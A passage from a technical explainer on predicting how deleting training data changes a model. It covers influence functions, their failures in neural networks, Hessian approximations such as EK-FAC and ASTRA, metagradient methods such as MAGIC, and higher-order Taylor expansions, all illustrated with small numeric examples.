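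This equation has to hold for every $w$. If we raise $w_j$ a little, the sum loses part of $\nabla \ell_j$, and the parameters must move until the other gradients make up for the loss. Differentiating with respect to $w_j$ at the full training set gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{dw_j} - \nabla \ell_j(\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{dw_j} = H^{-1}\nabla \ell_j(\theta).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the total loss. The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the rate at which the slope along parameter $a$ changes as parameter $b$ moves. The inverse Hessian converts a push on the parameters into a movement. A push of size 1 moves the model by 0.01 along a direction with curvature 100, but by 10 along a nearly flat direction with curvature 0.1.

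To predict a whole deletion, we follow this derivative from downweight 0 to downweight 1 and add up the members of $D$:

$$f(\mathbf{1}_D) - f(\mathbf{0}) \approx \nabla\phi(\theta)^\top H^{-1} \sum_{i \in D} \nabla \ell_i(\theta).$$

The prediction lies on the straight line that touches the response function at the full training set, which makes it additive.

The model trained on 1, 2 and 9 outputs 4. At 4, the squared distance to the 9 has gradient $2(4 - 9) = -10$, and the Hessian of the three squared distances is 6. The influence function therefore predicts that removing the 9 changes the output by $-10/6$, to 2.33. The true output without the 9 is 1.5. The prediction is too high because the response function gets steeper as the downweight grows, while the tangent at 0 keeps the initial slope.

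### Newton steps and the exact formula for linear regression

The influence function and the Newton step from the discussion of certified removal use the same gradient and differ only in the curvature they divide it by. The influence function uses the curvature of the loss on all the data, while the Newton step uses the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. *Approximate Data Deletion from Machine Learning Models* (Izzo, Smart and colleagues, 2021) compares the two formulas. In the three-number model, the Newton step divides by 4 instead of 6, which is why it reached 1.5 exactly.

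For a mean of $n$ numbers, deleting any $k$ of them has a true effect $n/(n-k)$ times as large as the influence function predicts. This error is negligible when $k$ is a tiny fraction of $n$. In models with more parameters, the error can be large even when $k$ is small, because a single example can account for much of the loss's curvature in some direction.

Linear regression shows this precisely. Let each row of $X$ hold the features of one training example, let $y$ hold the values to predict, and let $r = y - X\theta$ be the errors of the fitted model. The hat matrix $P = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$ turns the training values into the model's fitted values. Writing $X_D$, $r_D$ and $P_{DD}$ for the parts that belong to the deleted examples, the exact change in the parameters is

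$$\theta(\mathbf{1}_D) - \theta = -(X^\top X)^{-1} X_D^\top\,(I - P_{DD})^{-1}\,r_D.$$

Leaving out the factor $(I - P_{DD})^{-1}$ gives the influence function. For a single example $i$, this factor is $1/(1 - p_{ii})$, where $p_{ii}$ is the example's leverage, which ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the example's fitted value depends on the example itself. At a leverage of 0.9, the influence function predicts only a tenth of the true change. The leverages add up to the number of parameters, so a regression with half as many parameters as examples has an average leverage of 0.5, and its predictions for single deletions would typically be about half the true size.

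The off-diagonal entries of $P_{DD}$ account for overlap between the deleted examples. With the training numbers 1, 2, 9 and 9, deleting both 9s lowers the mean by 3.75. The influence function predicts a drop of 1.875, and adding the two exact single-deletion changes gives 2.5. The formula with the full $P_{DD}$ also gives 3.75.

Izzo and colleagues count the operations needed to delete $k$ examples from a model with $d$ parameters, assuming that the developer has already inverted the full Hessian. An influence update takes on the order of $d^2$ operations and an exact update $kd^2$, so there is little reason to accept the approximation for small deletions. They also suggest applying such formulas only to the last layer of a neural network. This estimates only how the deletion would affect the last layer, because the lower layers still depend on $D$.

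Logistic regression has no exact formula of this kind, and for other models a Newton step may require a new Hessian for every deletion set. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) analysed the errors of influence functions and Newton steps for such convex models, where the Newton step is often more accurate. Influence functions remain popular for large models because the same inverse Hessian can be reused for every deletion set.

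### What goes wrong in a neural network

The derivation assumes that the slope is zero where training ends, but developers usually stop training a neural network before it reaches a minimum. For example, the three-number model that takes small steps from 0 stopped at 2.007 after two passes, and at 0.525 when trained without the 9. The influence function at 2.007 predicts that removing the 9 would lower the result by 2.33, to −0.32. No run of this algorithm could end there, because it starts at 0 and only moves towards positive numbers. A Newton step on the remaining data gives 1.5, which is correct for a model trained to convergence, but this one stopped at 0.525.

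The Hessian of a neural network may also have no inverse. If the network has more parameters than the data can determine, the loss is flat in some directions, and inverting the Hessian would require dividing by zero curvature. In other directions the curvature may be negative, which means the current point isn't a minimum. The usual remedy is to replace $H$ with $G + \lambda I$, where $G$ is the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix. $G$ includes the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs but treats those outputs as linear in the parameters. For the usual losses, $G$ has no negative curvature, and the damping term $\lambda I$ adds a small positive curvature in every direction, so the sum has an inverse.

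Damping makes the inverse exist, but too much of it makes the predicted effects too small. With $\lambda = 1$, the push of size 1 from the earlier example still moves the model by about 0.01 along the steep direction, but by 0.91 instead of 10 along the flat one.

Finally, a neural network's loss can have many minima. The influence function describes a small shift of the minimum near the current parameters, but retraining from scratch may end at a different minimum. Fixing the seed removes the random differences between the two runs, but they may still diverge.

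### What the usual estimate approximates

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?*, found that damped influence functions approximate something other than retraining, which they called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of parameters that minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^n B_i(\theta, \hat\theta) \;-\; \sum_{i \in D} \ell_i(\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta - \hat\theta\|^2,$$

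where $\hat\theta$ are the finished model's parameters and $B_i$ measures how far the output on example $i$ has moved from the finished model's output. The middle term rewards a higher loss on the deleted examples. The other two penalize changes to the model's outputs on the training data and to its parameters. In short, the PBRF is the result of making the finished model worse on $D$ while disturbing it as little as possible elsewhere.

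For the three-number model at its minimum, $B_i$ is the squared change in the output. With $\lambda = 0$, the PBRF is 1.5, the same as the retrained model's output. But for the model that stopped at 2.007, the PBRF is −1.49, while the retrained model outputs 0.525. The influence function's −0.32 is a first-order approximation to −1.49, so a better approximation would be further from the retrained model's output.

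*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the gap to the derivation's assumptions that retraining starts from the finished parameters and that the model has converged. Averaging influence scores over several models trained with different seeds can help with the first assumption, but it requires training those models. Addressing the second requires derivatives that follow the training run itself. So when a paper tests influence estimates only against the PBRF, a good score shows that its approximation is accurate but not that the estimates match retraining.

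### Inverting a matrix too large to store

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries, which is too many to store, but predictions need only the product of its inverse with a vector. For a given measurement, one can compute $q = (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\phi$ once. Each deleted example then requires its own gradient and an inner product with $q$, so the time grows with the size of $D$, not with $n$. Searching the whole dataset for the most influential examples takes much longer because it needs a gradient for every training example.

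Koh and Liang computed the product by repeated multiplication. The method rests on the geometric series

$$\frac{1}{a} = 1 + (1 - a) + (1 - a)^2 + \dots$$

for a number $a$ between 0 and 2. The same series works for a suitably scaled matrix, and a computer can multiply the matrix by a vector without ever writing the matrix down. For $a = 0.5$, ten terms give 1.998 instead of 2. For $a = 0.01$, a hundred terms give only 63 instead of 100. The flat directions of the loss correspond to small values of $a$, so the method may need thousands of iterations.

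Wang and colleagues show that stopping the series early, after $J$ iterations with step size $\alpha$, is roughly equivalent to adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the intended damping was 0.014 and the best step size for this method was 0.01. By their formula, stopping after 200 iterations would add 0.5, about 36 times the intended damping.

EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, replaces the iterations with a simplified matrix. It treats the network's layers as unrelated, so each layer gets its own block. It approximates the curvature within a block by combining two smaller tables, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other describing how the gradients at its outputs vary together. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights and a block of $10^{12}$ entries, but the two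 tables have about a million entries each. The tables supply a set of directions, and the eigenvalue correction comes from measuring the curvature along each direction separately. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC to compute influence functions for language models with billions of parameters.

EK-FAC's simplifications leave an error that more computation does not remove, because real layers interact and a layer's inputs are not independent of its output gradients. Image classifiers often use convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across a picture. EK-FAC needs two further simplifications for these layers and does noticeably worse on them.

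Wang and colleagues combine the two approaches in ASTRA, which starts from the EK-FAC answer and corrects it with the iterative method, using the EK-FAC matrix to take longer steps in flat directions. In their experiments, 200 or 300 iterations were enough. They tested it in seven settings, from small regression tasks to GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The tests used 100 random halves of the training data and averaged the results of 10 to 100 retrainings on each half.

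ASTRA influence functions had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of around 0.5 in many of these settings. Averaging the influence scores from several models often raised the LDS to 0.6. The gain was largest for a convolutional network on part of CIFAR-10, where ASTRA with averaging reached 0.6 and EK-FAC influence functions reached 0.25. The true values are averages over many seeds, so seed noise probably explains only a small part of the remaining distance from 1.

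Another of their experiments supports the view that the inverse itself matters. When they kept only the high-curvature directions of the solution, the LDS fell substantially on both datasets they tried, so shortcuts that discard or heavily damp the low-curvature directions remove information about the outcome of retraining.

TRAK avoids the large matrix in a different way, by shortening the gradients. It first approximates the network as linear around its final parameters, so that the network can be treated as a logistic regression whose input features are gradients. It then multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which reduces it from perhaps millions of numbers to a few hundred or a few thousand while roughly preserving the inner products between gradients. This makes the matrix in the influence formula small enough to invert directly. TRAK usually averages the results over several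 trained models.

A longer projection preserves more information but does not always give better predictions. Wang and colleagues tried eight lengths from 128 to 20,480 on CIFAR-10, and 512 worked best. Both ASTRA versions generally had a higher LDS than TRAK in their comparison, though TRAK's short gradients take less space to store and less compute to reuse.

### Correcting the sum for groups

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found that influence functions systematically underestimate the effects of removing groups of examples. The regression formula shows how this can happen even when the prediction for each single example is good. The true effect of deleting $k$ identical examples, each with leverage $p$, is $1/(1 - kp)$ times the influence estimate. At a leverage of 0.05, deleting one example has an effect about 5% larger than predicted, and deleting ten copies has twice the predicted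 effect.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a second-order term for the measurement. Let $u_D = H^{-1}\sum_{i \in D}\nabla\ell_i$ be the usual estimate of the change in parameters, and let $H_\phi$ be the Hessian of the measurement. Their prediction is

$$f(\mathbf{1}_D) - f(\mathbf{0}) \approx \nabla\phi^\top u_D + \tfrac{1}{2}\,u_D^\top H_\phi\,u_D.$$

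The second term is a sum over pairs of deleted examples. If ten near-copies all move the parameters in the same direction, the first term is ten times as large as it would be for one copy, and the second is a hundred times as large. For logistic regression, they prove that similar examples with the same label are redundant and that similar examples with different labels complement each other, because together those examples show where the boundary between the classes lies.

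In the three-number model, let the measurement be the squared error on a new number, 2. The error is 4 with the 9 in the training set and 0.25 without it. The plain influence function predicts an impossible error of −2.67, while the corrected version predicts 0.11. But the corrected version still estimates the parameter as 2.33, when the true value is 1.5. If the new number is 1, the true error after the deletion is again 0.25. The plain version predicts −1 and the corrected version predicts 1.78, which is slightly further off. The errors of the two first-order steps can partly cancel, so correcting only one step does not always help.

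The researchers tested the correction by removing groups of similar examples, retraining, and comparing the true and predicted effects in six combinations of dataset and model. The rank correlation between the true effects and the predictions of plain influence functions ranged from strong on handwritten digits to nearly zero in the harder cases. The corrected version was best in all six and improved the correlation by up to 0.67. An older correction by Basu, You and Feizi (2020), which instead expands the change in parameters to second order, gave unstable results.

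They also used the method to choose 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing the examples with the highest individual influence gave an average score of 57.3 over seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for a random choice. With the interaction term, the average was 66.9. This experiment concerns adding data, but it shows that summing individual effects can work badly for a set chosen by those effects.

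*Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) corrects the estimate of the parameters. A group's total influence can be near zero because every member matters little or because large opposing effects cancel, and the total alone doesn't show which. The method clusters members that shift the parameters in similar ways and computes one combined shift per cluster. It then chooses a separate multiplier for each cluster by subtracting the curvature of the deleted examples from an objective and minimizing the result.

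This amounts to a Newton step restricted to a few directions. With a single cluster in the three-number model, the best multiplier is 1.5, which turns the predicted change of −1.67 into the exact change, −2.5. With several clusters, the method can enlarge some contributions more than others.

On logistic regression and two small neural networks, the corrected estimates explained more of the variation in the true changes, as defined by the PBRF, than plain group influence did. Because the test used the PBRF as ground truth and the groups were random samples of the training data, the results don't show how well the method would predict the effect of retraining without a coherent group, such as one artist's work.

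### Where the methods stand for language models

For repeated questions about one model, a developer would like to store the gradient of every training example in advance. A separate paper by Heo and colleagues, from September 2026, studies how to compress these gradients before anyone knows what the questions will be, as precomputation in Gunn's sense requires. They prove which compressed form of a given length has the smallest worst-case error, averaged over the training examples, among all linear ones. Their method, EOGP, approximates it in three steps:

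1. Use EK-FAC to rescale each gradient and keep its components along the directions with the most curvature.
2. Find the combinations of these components that vary most across training examples, and keep only those.
3. Store just the sign of each remaining number, plus one average size per layer component. For example, 0.3, −0.5 and 0.1 become plus, minus, plus and the size 0.3.

The gradient of the measurement keeps its full precision. The savings for versions of the open language model OLMo 2 are large:

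| Parameters | Full gradient, per example | Compressed, per example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.1 GB | 29 KB |
| 7 billion | 13.0 GB | 58 KB |
| 13 billion | 25.4 GB | 72 KB |
| 32 billion | 62.4 GB | 116 KB |

For the largest model, the matrices that all examples share take another 481 GB. Compressing one example takes about a quarter of a second on a current data-centre processor. One hundred million examples would need about 11.6 TB and take about 286 days to compress on a single processor, so a developer would have to spread the work over many processors.

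Predictions were compared directly with retraining only for GPT-2, the smallest model in the study. A full gradient for GPT-2 takes 162 MB. EOGP at 96 KB per example had a higher LDS than every competing compression method at 1,536 KB. At 384 KB, its LDS was close to that of an uncompressed influence function that uses a simpler relative of EK-FAC. Removing the training passages that EOGP ranked highest also harmed the retrained model more than removing those that the competing methods ranked highest.

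Retraining OLMo 2 was too expensive, so the researchers checked how well the compressed scores reproduced the ranking from uncompressed EK-FAC. On GPT-2, methods that agreed more closely with EK-FAC also tended to have a higher LDS, with rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.95 for two measures of agreement. EK-FAC is therefore a reasonable reference for comparing compression methods. But this doesn't show that EK-FAC predicts how a 32-billion-parameter model would behave after retraining, and even perfect compression would reproduce any errors EK-FAC makes. The OLMo 2 tests also covered only 1,000 candidate examples from the fine-tuning data, and none from the far larger pretraining collection.

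In October 2026, Yu and colleagues found a problem that better matrix inversion may not solve. Most of the tokens in a document say nothing about the fact in question, and averaging over all of them hides the few that do. The standard loss makes this worse. If the model gives the correct next token probability $p$, then

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1 - p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1 - p}\right).$$

A token that the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore contributes only a hundredth of its log-odds gradient, even if it contains the fact that someone wants to trace.

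Yu and colleagues tried replacing the loss with the negative log-odds and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document. They tested these changes separately and together on the simplest gradient method, which multiplies the two gradients without a Hessian, in their invented-facts experiment with 50 documents per fact. The share of relevant documents among the top 50 was 0.01 with the standard procedure, 0.30 with token selection alone, 0.35 with log-odds alone and 1.00 with both. On a separate benchmark that involves retraining, log-odds gradients improved TRAK, EK-FAC and the simple method by up to 4.9 times.

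These changes improve how well documents are found. Deleting data removes its standard loss from training, so a score based on log-odds no longer estimates the derivative of the response function, and its size can't be read directly as a predicted change.

Damping may explain part of the problem with confident tokens. Suppose one parameter controls the log-odds of a single token and no other data affect it. At $p = 0.99$ the gradient has size 0.01 and the curvature is 0.0099, so the ratio of gradient to curvature is about 1. Adding damping of 0.1 to the curvature reduces the ratio to 0.09. A document that the model has learned thoroughly then appears to have had little effect on it, although the document's gradient may have been large early in training. Differentiating through the training run uses the gradient from when the model trained on the document.

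## Differentiating through the whole training run

A training run is one long calculation that turns data weights into a model. If every step is differentiable, the response function has an exact derivative with respect to each downweight, which can be computed without assuming that training reached a minimum. MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom's method, computes this derivative. A metagradient is a derivative taken through training with respect to something chosen beforehand, such as the data weights.

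Earlier methods approximated the same quantity. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to a 2019 formula by Hara and colleagues, which follows the effect of one example through the later steps of plain gradient descent. SOURCE (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) splits the run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each. MAGIC differentiates through the optimizer's actual steps.

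### Working backwards from the measurement

Let $s_t$ be the optimizer state after $t$ steps, meaning everything the next step needs. For plain gradient descent this is just the parameters, and for Adam it also includes the two running averages. Step $t$ computes $s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, w)$, and there are $T$ steps in all. After training forwards as usual, MAGIC goes through the steps in reverse:

1. At the end of training, compute $\Delta_T = \nabla\phi(s_T)$, the sensitivity of the measurement to the final state.
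2. Load the state $s_t$ and the batch from the step before, beginning with $t = T-1$.
3. Compute $\beta_t = (\partial h_t/\partial w)^\top \Delta_{t+1}$, the effect that the downweights have on the measurement through this one step.
4. Compute $\Delta_t = (\partial h_t/\partial s_t)^\top \Delta_{t+1}$, the sensitivity of the measurement to the state one step earlier.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 back to $t = 0$ and add up all the $\beta_t$. The sum is the derivative of $f$ at the full training set.

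For plain gradient descent, steps 3 and 4 become

$$\beta_{t,i} = \eta_t\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta_t)^\top \Delta_{t+1} \quad (i \in B_t), \qquad \Delta_t = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,\Delta_{t+1},$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch's loss at $\theta_t$. An example outside the batch gets nothing from that step. The gradient of example $i$ is the one at $\theta_t$, not the one at the end of training. The factor $I - \eta_t H_t$ accounts for later training, which can shrink or enlarge the effect of an earlier step. No Hessian has to be inverted or even written down, because standard software can compute the product $H_t\Delta_{t+1}$ directly.

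Here is the calculation for two steps and one parameter. The parameter starts at 0, and the model trains on the number 2, then 9. The loss is half the squared distance between the parameter and the number, and the learning rate is 0.5, so each step moves the parameter halfway to the number. The parameter goes from 0 to 1 and then to 5. The measurement is the parameter itself.

- At the end, $\Delta_2 = 1$.
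- The second step used the 9 when the parameter was 1, so the gradient was $1 - 9 = -8$. The 9 gets $0.5 \times (-8) \times 1 = -4$.
- The loss has curvature 1, so $\Delta_1 = (1 - 0.5) \times 1 = 0.5$.
- The first step used the 2 when the parameter was 0, so the gradient was −2. The 2 gets $0.5 \times (-2) \times 0.5 = -0.5$.

Deleting the 9 should therefore change the output from 5 to 1, and deleting the 2 should change it to 4.5. Both predictions are exactly right. For deleting both numbers, the sum of the scores gives 0.5, but a model that skips both steps stays at 0. The full response function is

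$$f(w_1, w_2) = 5 - 0.5\,w_1 - 4\,w_2 - 0.5\,w_1 w_2,$$

and the derivative at zero misses the last term.

The same calculation works for the run that stopped early. That model took two passes over 1, 2 and 9 and ended at 2.007. The influence function predicted that training without the 9 would give −0.32. The metagradient calculation adds −0.635 to 2.007 for the 9's first use and −0.777 for its second, which gives a prediction of 0.595. Retraining without the 9 gives 0.525.

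### Recovering the old states

Training produces the states in order, but the backward calculation uses them in reverse. With Adam, each state holds three numbers per parameter, so saving one state of the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 takes about 1.5 GB at four bytes per number, and saving 1,024 of them takes about 1.5 TB. Differentiating the whole run in one go with standard software takes even more space, because the software stores the intermediate results of every operation. According to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), that would take terabytes even for a simple classifier of handwritten digits.

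Their algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and recomputes the others. This works if training is deterministic, because rerunning it from a saved state then reproduces the later states exactly. With 1,024 steps and a branching factor of 2, REPLAY saves the starting state and state 512. To reach the end of the run, it trains again from state 512 and saves state 768, then trains from there and saves state 896, and so on until it holds two neighbouring states. It differentiates through the step between them, deletes what it no longer needs, and moves back to the previous pair.

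With a branching factor of $k$, REPLAY divides each stretch into $k$ parts. It holds at most about $k\log_k T$ states at once and recomputes at most about $T\log_k T$ steps. For $T = 1{,}024$ and $k = 2$, the logarithm is 10, so the limits are 20 states and 10,240 steps. GPT-2 would then need about 30 GB of storage instead of 1.5 TB. A larger $k$ uses more storage and less computation. With $k = 32$, the limits are 64 states and 2,048 steps. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library for data attribution, offers a scheme with a similar trade-off, in which computation grows in proportion to $T$ and disk space in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$.

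In practice, Ilyas and Engstrom put the cost of one metagradient at 3 to 5 times that of training the model.

### Results on random deletions

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on three models. They deleted random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same random choices, and computed the LDS.

- ResNet-9, a small image classifier, trained from scratch for 12 passes over the 50,000 photos in CIFAR-10. The measurements were the losses on 50 test photos. With 1% of the data missing, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, and the best score from TRAK or EK-FAC was 0.25.
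- GPT-2, fine-tuned for four passes over 4,608 passages of Wikipedia text. The measurements were the losses on 50 other passages, and MAGIC's LDS was again close to 1.
- Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on roughly 300,000 examples of instructions and answers. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones alone. The measurements were the losses on 32 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With 1% of the data missing, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, and the other methods did no better than chance.

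Quirke and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment with their own code and 400 retrained models. MAGIC had an LDS of 0.983, compared with 0.387 for SOURCE and 0.257 for EK-FAC. Part of this gap may arise because these tests score every method on one particular training run, while the other methods are better suited to predicting an average over runs. But even when scored against averages, the best influence functions mostly reached about 0.5 to 0.6.

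MAGIC becomes less accurate as more data is deleted, because the response function curves away from its tangent. Ilyas and Engstrom report a clear decline by the time 20% is missing, but how soon the curvature matters depends on the model. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) retrained 300 models for each share of missing data. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS fell from 0.91 with 1% missing to 0.78 with 5% missing. For a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories, the LDS was above 0.99 in both cases.

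All of these subsets were random, and the effect of deleting a deliberately chosen subset can be much harder to predict. In the earlier example of two documents that state the same fact, the exact derivative is zero for each copy, so MAGIC would wrongly predict that deleting both has no effect.

Quirke and colleagues tried removing a chosen set of training data, using a much larger model. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model with LoRA on 130 million tokens, mostly about biology, and used MAGIC to score every token for its effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the 10% of tokens scored as most influential raised the test loss by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. This is good evidence that MAGIC can find influential data at this scale, but it doesn't show whether the predicted increase was close to 0.062.

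### Training from scratch

In the language model experiments, MAGIC covered only the training that came after pretraining. The scores therefore don't cover the pretraining data, which is where most of a language model's knowledge comes from.

*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to a language model with 86 million parameters, trained from scratch on half web text and half arithmetic in four formats. The measurements were the model's losses on arithmetic problems of a kind it had not seen. The method failed over the full run of 30,518 steps, with 44.7% of the scores infinite or undefined. The backward sensitivity $\Delta_t$ grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$, while the usual 32-bit number format can represent values only up to about $3 \times 10^{38}$.

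They then limited the size of $\Delta_t$ during the backward pass. This made all the scores finite, but the LDS was 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. Each figure comes from retraining on only 12 subsets, so neither differs reliably from zero. Still, a method as accurate as MAGIC was in fine-tuning would almost certainly have scored far higher.

Differentiating through short stretches of the same kind of training worked well. The researchers took a 152-million-parameter model at four points in its training, continued each time for 100 steps on new data, and differentiated through only those steps. The median LDS was at least 0.86 at all four points and at least 0.99 at three of them. With the smaller model, a stretch of 400 steps scored −0.08, but it also used smaller batches, so the length may not be the only cause. The 100-step scores measure how well the method predicts the effect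 of removing text from those steps alone. This is narrower than a full deletion, because the model may have seen similar text earlier.

A category of training text may still be important even if its scores add up to nearly zero. In the same study, worked examples of arithmetic were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful pieces of text, and their average score was close to zero, so adding up the scores would predict little effect from removing them all. But when the researchers removed all worked examples and trained for eight passes over the remaining data, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of random data. The two experiments covered different lengths of training, so this isn't a direct test of the prediction.

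Deng and colleagues found a similar dependence on training length in a method related to MAGIC that uses approximate curvature. Its estimates were better for examples used near the end of training and for lower learning rates. On a small classifier of handwritten digits, the rank correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.205 at a learning rate of 0.001 and 0.786 at 0.00001. Differentiating the optimizer actually used also helped. For GPT-2 trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, the correlation rose from 0.43 with a formula that assumed plain gradient descent to 0.83 with one that followed AdamW.

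Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, which often makes the rest of the run stable enough to differentiate. However, MAGIC then leaves out the effect of the data used in those first steps. They also had to adjust some training recipes, for example by adding a small constant inside Adam's square root, because the metagradients of ordinary recipes are often infinite or useless. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, a 2026 paper on choosing training data for larger models, splits the run into segments and differentiates through them instead of the whole run at once.

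Even accurate scores may apply to only one training run. In the arithmetic experiments, the rankings of individual pieces of text had a correlation of at most 0.09 between runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers. *Small edits, large models* (2026) applied MAGIC to 236 training documents and found steadier results. For questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential documents in each of five training orders were all Wikipedia edits on that subject, though their ranking within the top ten changed somewhat.

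### One backward run per measurement

Once the scores for a measurement are computed, MAGIC can predict the effect of any deletion set by adding up the scores of its members. But the backward pass starts from the gradient of that measurement, so each new measurement requires a new backward pass. MAGIC's precomputation, in Gunn's sense, therefore requires $\phi$ but not $D$.

MAGIC took about 15 minutes on an A100 for one CIFAR-10 test photo, and Ilyas and Engstrom describe TRAK and EK-FAC as 20 to 100 times slower. But MAGIC's running time grows in proportion to the number of test photos, while that of the other two methods hardly grows. MAGIC would take about 104 days on one A100 to compute scores for all 10,000 test photos.

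Chen and colleagues reduce this cost by combining measurements. Differentiation is linear, so a backward pass that starts from the sum of two gradients returns the sum of the two sets of scores. A limited number of well-chosen combinations can therefore give approximate scores for many measurements. Their method SPELL chooses the combinations with the aim of a high average LDS. These are its results for 500 measurements with 1% of the data missing:

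| Backward passes | CIFAR-10 classifier | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL keeps about half of MAGIC's LDS with a fifth of the backward passes. That beats the other low-compute methods tested, but it loses most of the accuracy that made MAGIC attractive. A second method, MAGE, is designed to recover the scores themselves. With 100 passes on CIFAR-10, its overall relative error was only 0.16, but its LDS was 0.34. Measurements with large scores dominate the overall error, so MAGE can achieve a low error by approximating those well, even if it ranks subsets badly for the other measurements.

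Both methods need to separate each combined result into the parts that belong to each measurement. To do this, they add a forward pass after every backward pass, an idea that Chen and colleagues credit to Gunn. A forward pass takes one chosen change in the data weights and follows its effect on the parameters from the first training step to the last. The resulting change in the final parameters can be reused for every measurement by multiplying it by that measurement's gradient. A forward pass therefore works without choosing $\phi$ in advance, though it needs a direction in which to change the data weights.

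## Predicting with higher-order derivatives in random directions

Gunn's scheme runs forward passes that follow random changes in the data weights, and it computes the first, second, third and higher derivatives. The stored results can then be used to make predictions for deletion sets and measurements chosen later, without assuming additivity. If each pass followed the deletion of one particular set, every new question would need its own pass.

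### Adding terms to the tangent

Influence functions and MAGIC both predict along the tangent of the response function at the full training set. A Taylor series corrects the tangent with terms in $w^2$, $w^3$ and so on, all calculated from derivatives at that same point. For the model trained on 1, 2 and 9, with downweight $w$ on the 9,

$$f(w) = \frac{12 - 9w}{3 - w} = 4 - \frac{5}{3}w - \frac{5}{9}w^2 - \frac{5}{27}w^3 - \dots$$

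At $w = 1$, stopping after order one, two or three gives 2.33, 1.78 or 1.59. The true value is 1.5, and every further order cuts the remaining error to a third. Other questions about the same model need more orders:

| Highest order | Output without the 9 | Output without the 2 and the 9 | Squared error on a new number, 2, without the 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.33 | 3.00 | −2.67 |
| 2 | 1.78 | 2.33 | −2.11 |
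| 3 | 1.59 | 1.89 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 1.53 | 1.59 | −0.32 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.40 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 1.50 | 1.26 | 0.15 |
| True value | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Deleting two of the three numbers is a larger change, and each order then removes only a third of the remaining error. The last column converges slowly because squaring the error adds curvature. The interaction-aware formula of Heo and colleagues, which expands only the measurement to second order, predicted 0.11 for this case, which is closer to the true value than the full expansion gets before order six. So a complete second-order expansion isn't always better than a partial one, although in this example the full expansion eventually reaches the right answer as more orders are added.

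Heo and colleagues stopped short of a second-order expansion of how the minimum of a neural network's loss moves as the data weights change. They consider such an expansion unreliable because the minimum need not move smoothly. Gunn avoids this difficulty by expanding the training run itself, as MAGIC does to first order. The higher derivatives may still be enormous, in which case the scheme fails.

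With many training examples, the series is

$$f(w) = f(\mathbf{0}) + \sum_i T_i w_i + \sum_{i,j} T_{ij} w_i w_j + \sum_{i,j,k} T_{ijk} w_i w_j w_k + \dots$$

The coefficients $T_{ij}$ describe pairs, and the coefficients $T_{ijk}$ describe triples. The full list of order-$r$ coefficients, $T^{(r)}$, has $n^r$ entries. When $D$ is deleted, the order-$r$ term is the sum of the entries whose indices all lie in $D$. For the 18 names with an "x" in the microgpt example, the order-two term sums $18^2 = 324$ entries.

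Precomputation happens before anyone has chosen $D$, so it would have to store every entry. For the 50,000 photos of CIFAR-10, there are 2.5 billion entries at order two and 125 trillion at order three. Rearranging the indices doesn't change an entry, so about one sixth of the order-three entries would suffice, but that is still about 21 trillion numbers for a single measurement.

### Training on polynomials

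Taylor-mode differentiation can compute derivatives of several orders in one training run by using polynomials in place of numbers. It sets the downweights to multiples of a symbol $z$, carries $z$ through every training step, and drops all powers of $z$ above a chosen degree $s$. *Automatically Bounding the Taylor Remainder Series* (2022) describes the technique as evaluating a function with operators that accept and return polynomials.

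We can work through the two-step example from the discussion of MAGIC by hand. The parameter starts at 0 and moves halfway towards 2, then halfway towards 9, ending at 5. To delete both 2 and 9, we give each a downweight of $z$.

1. The first step moves the parameter from 0 by $(1 - z) \times 1$, to $1 - z$.
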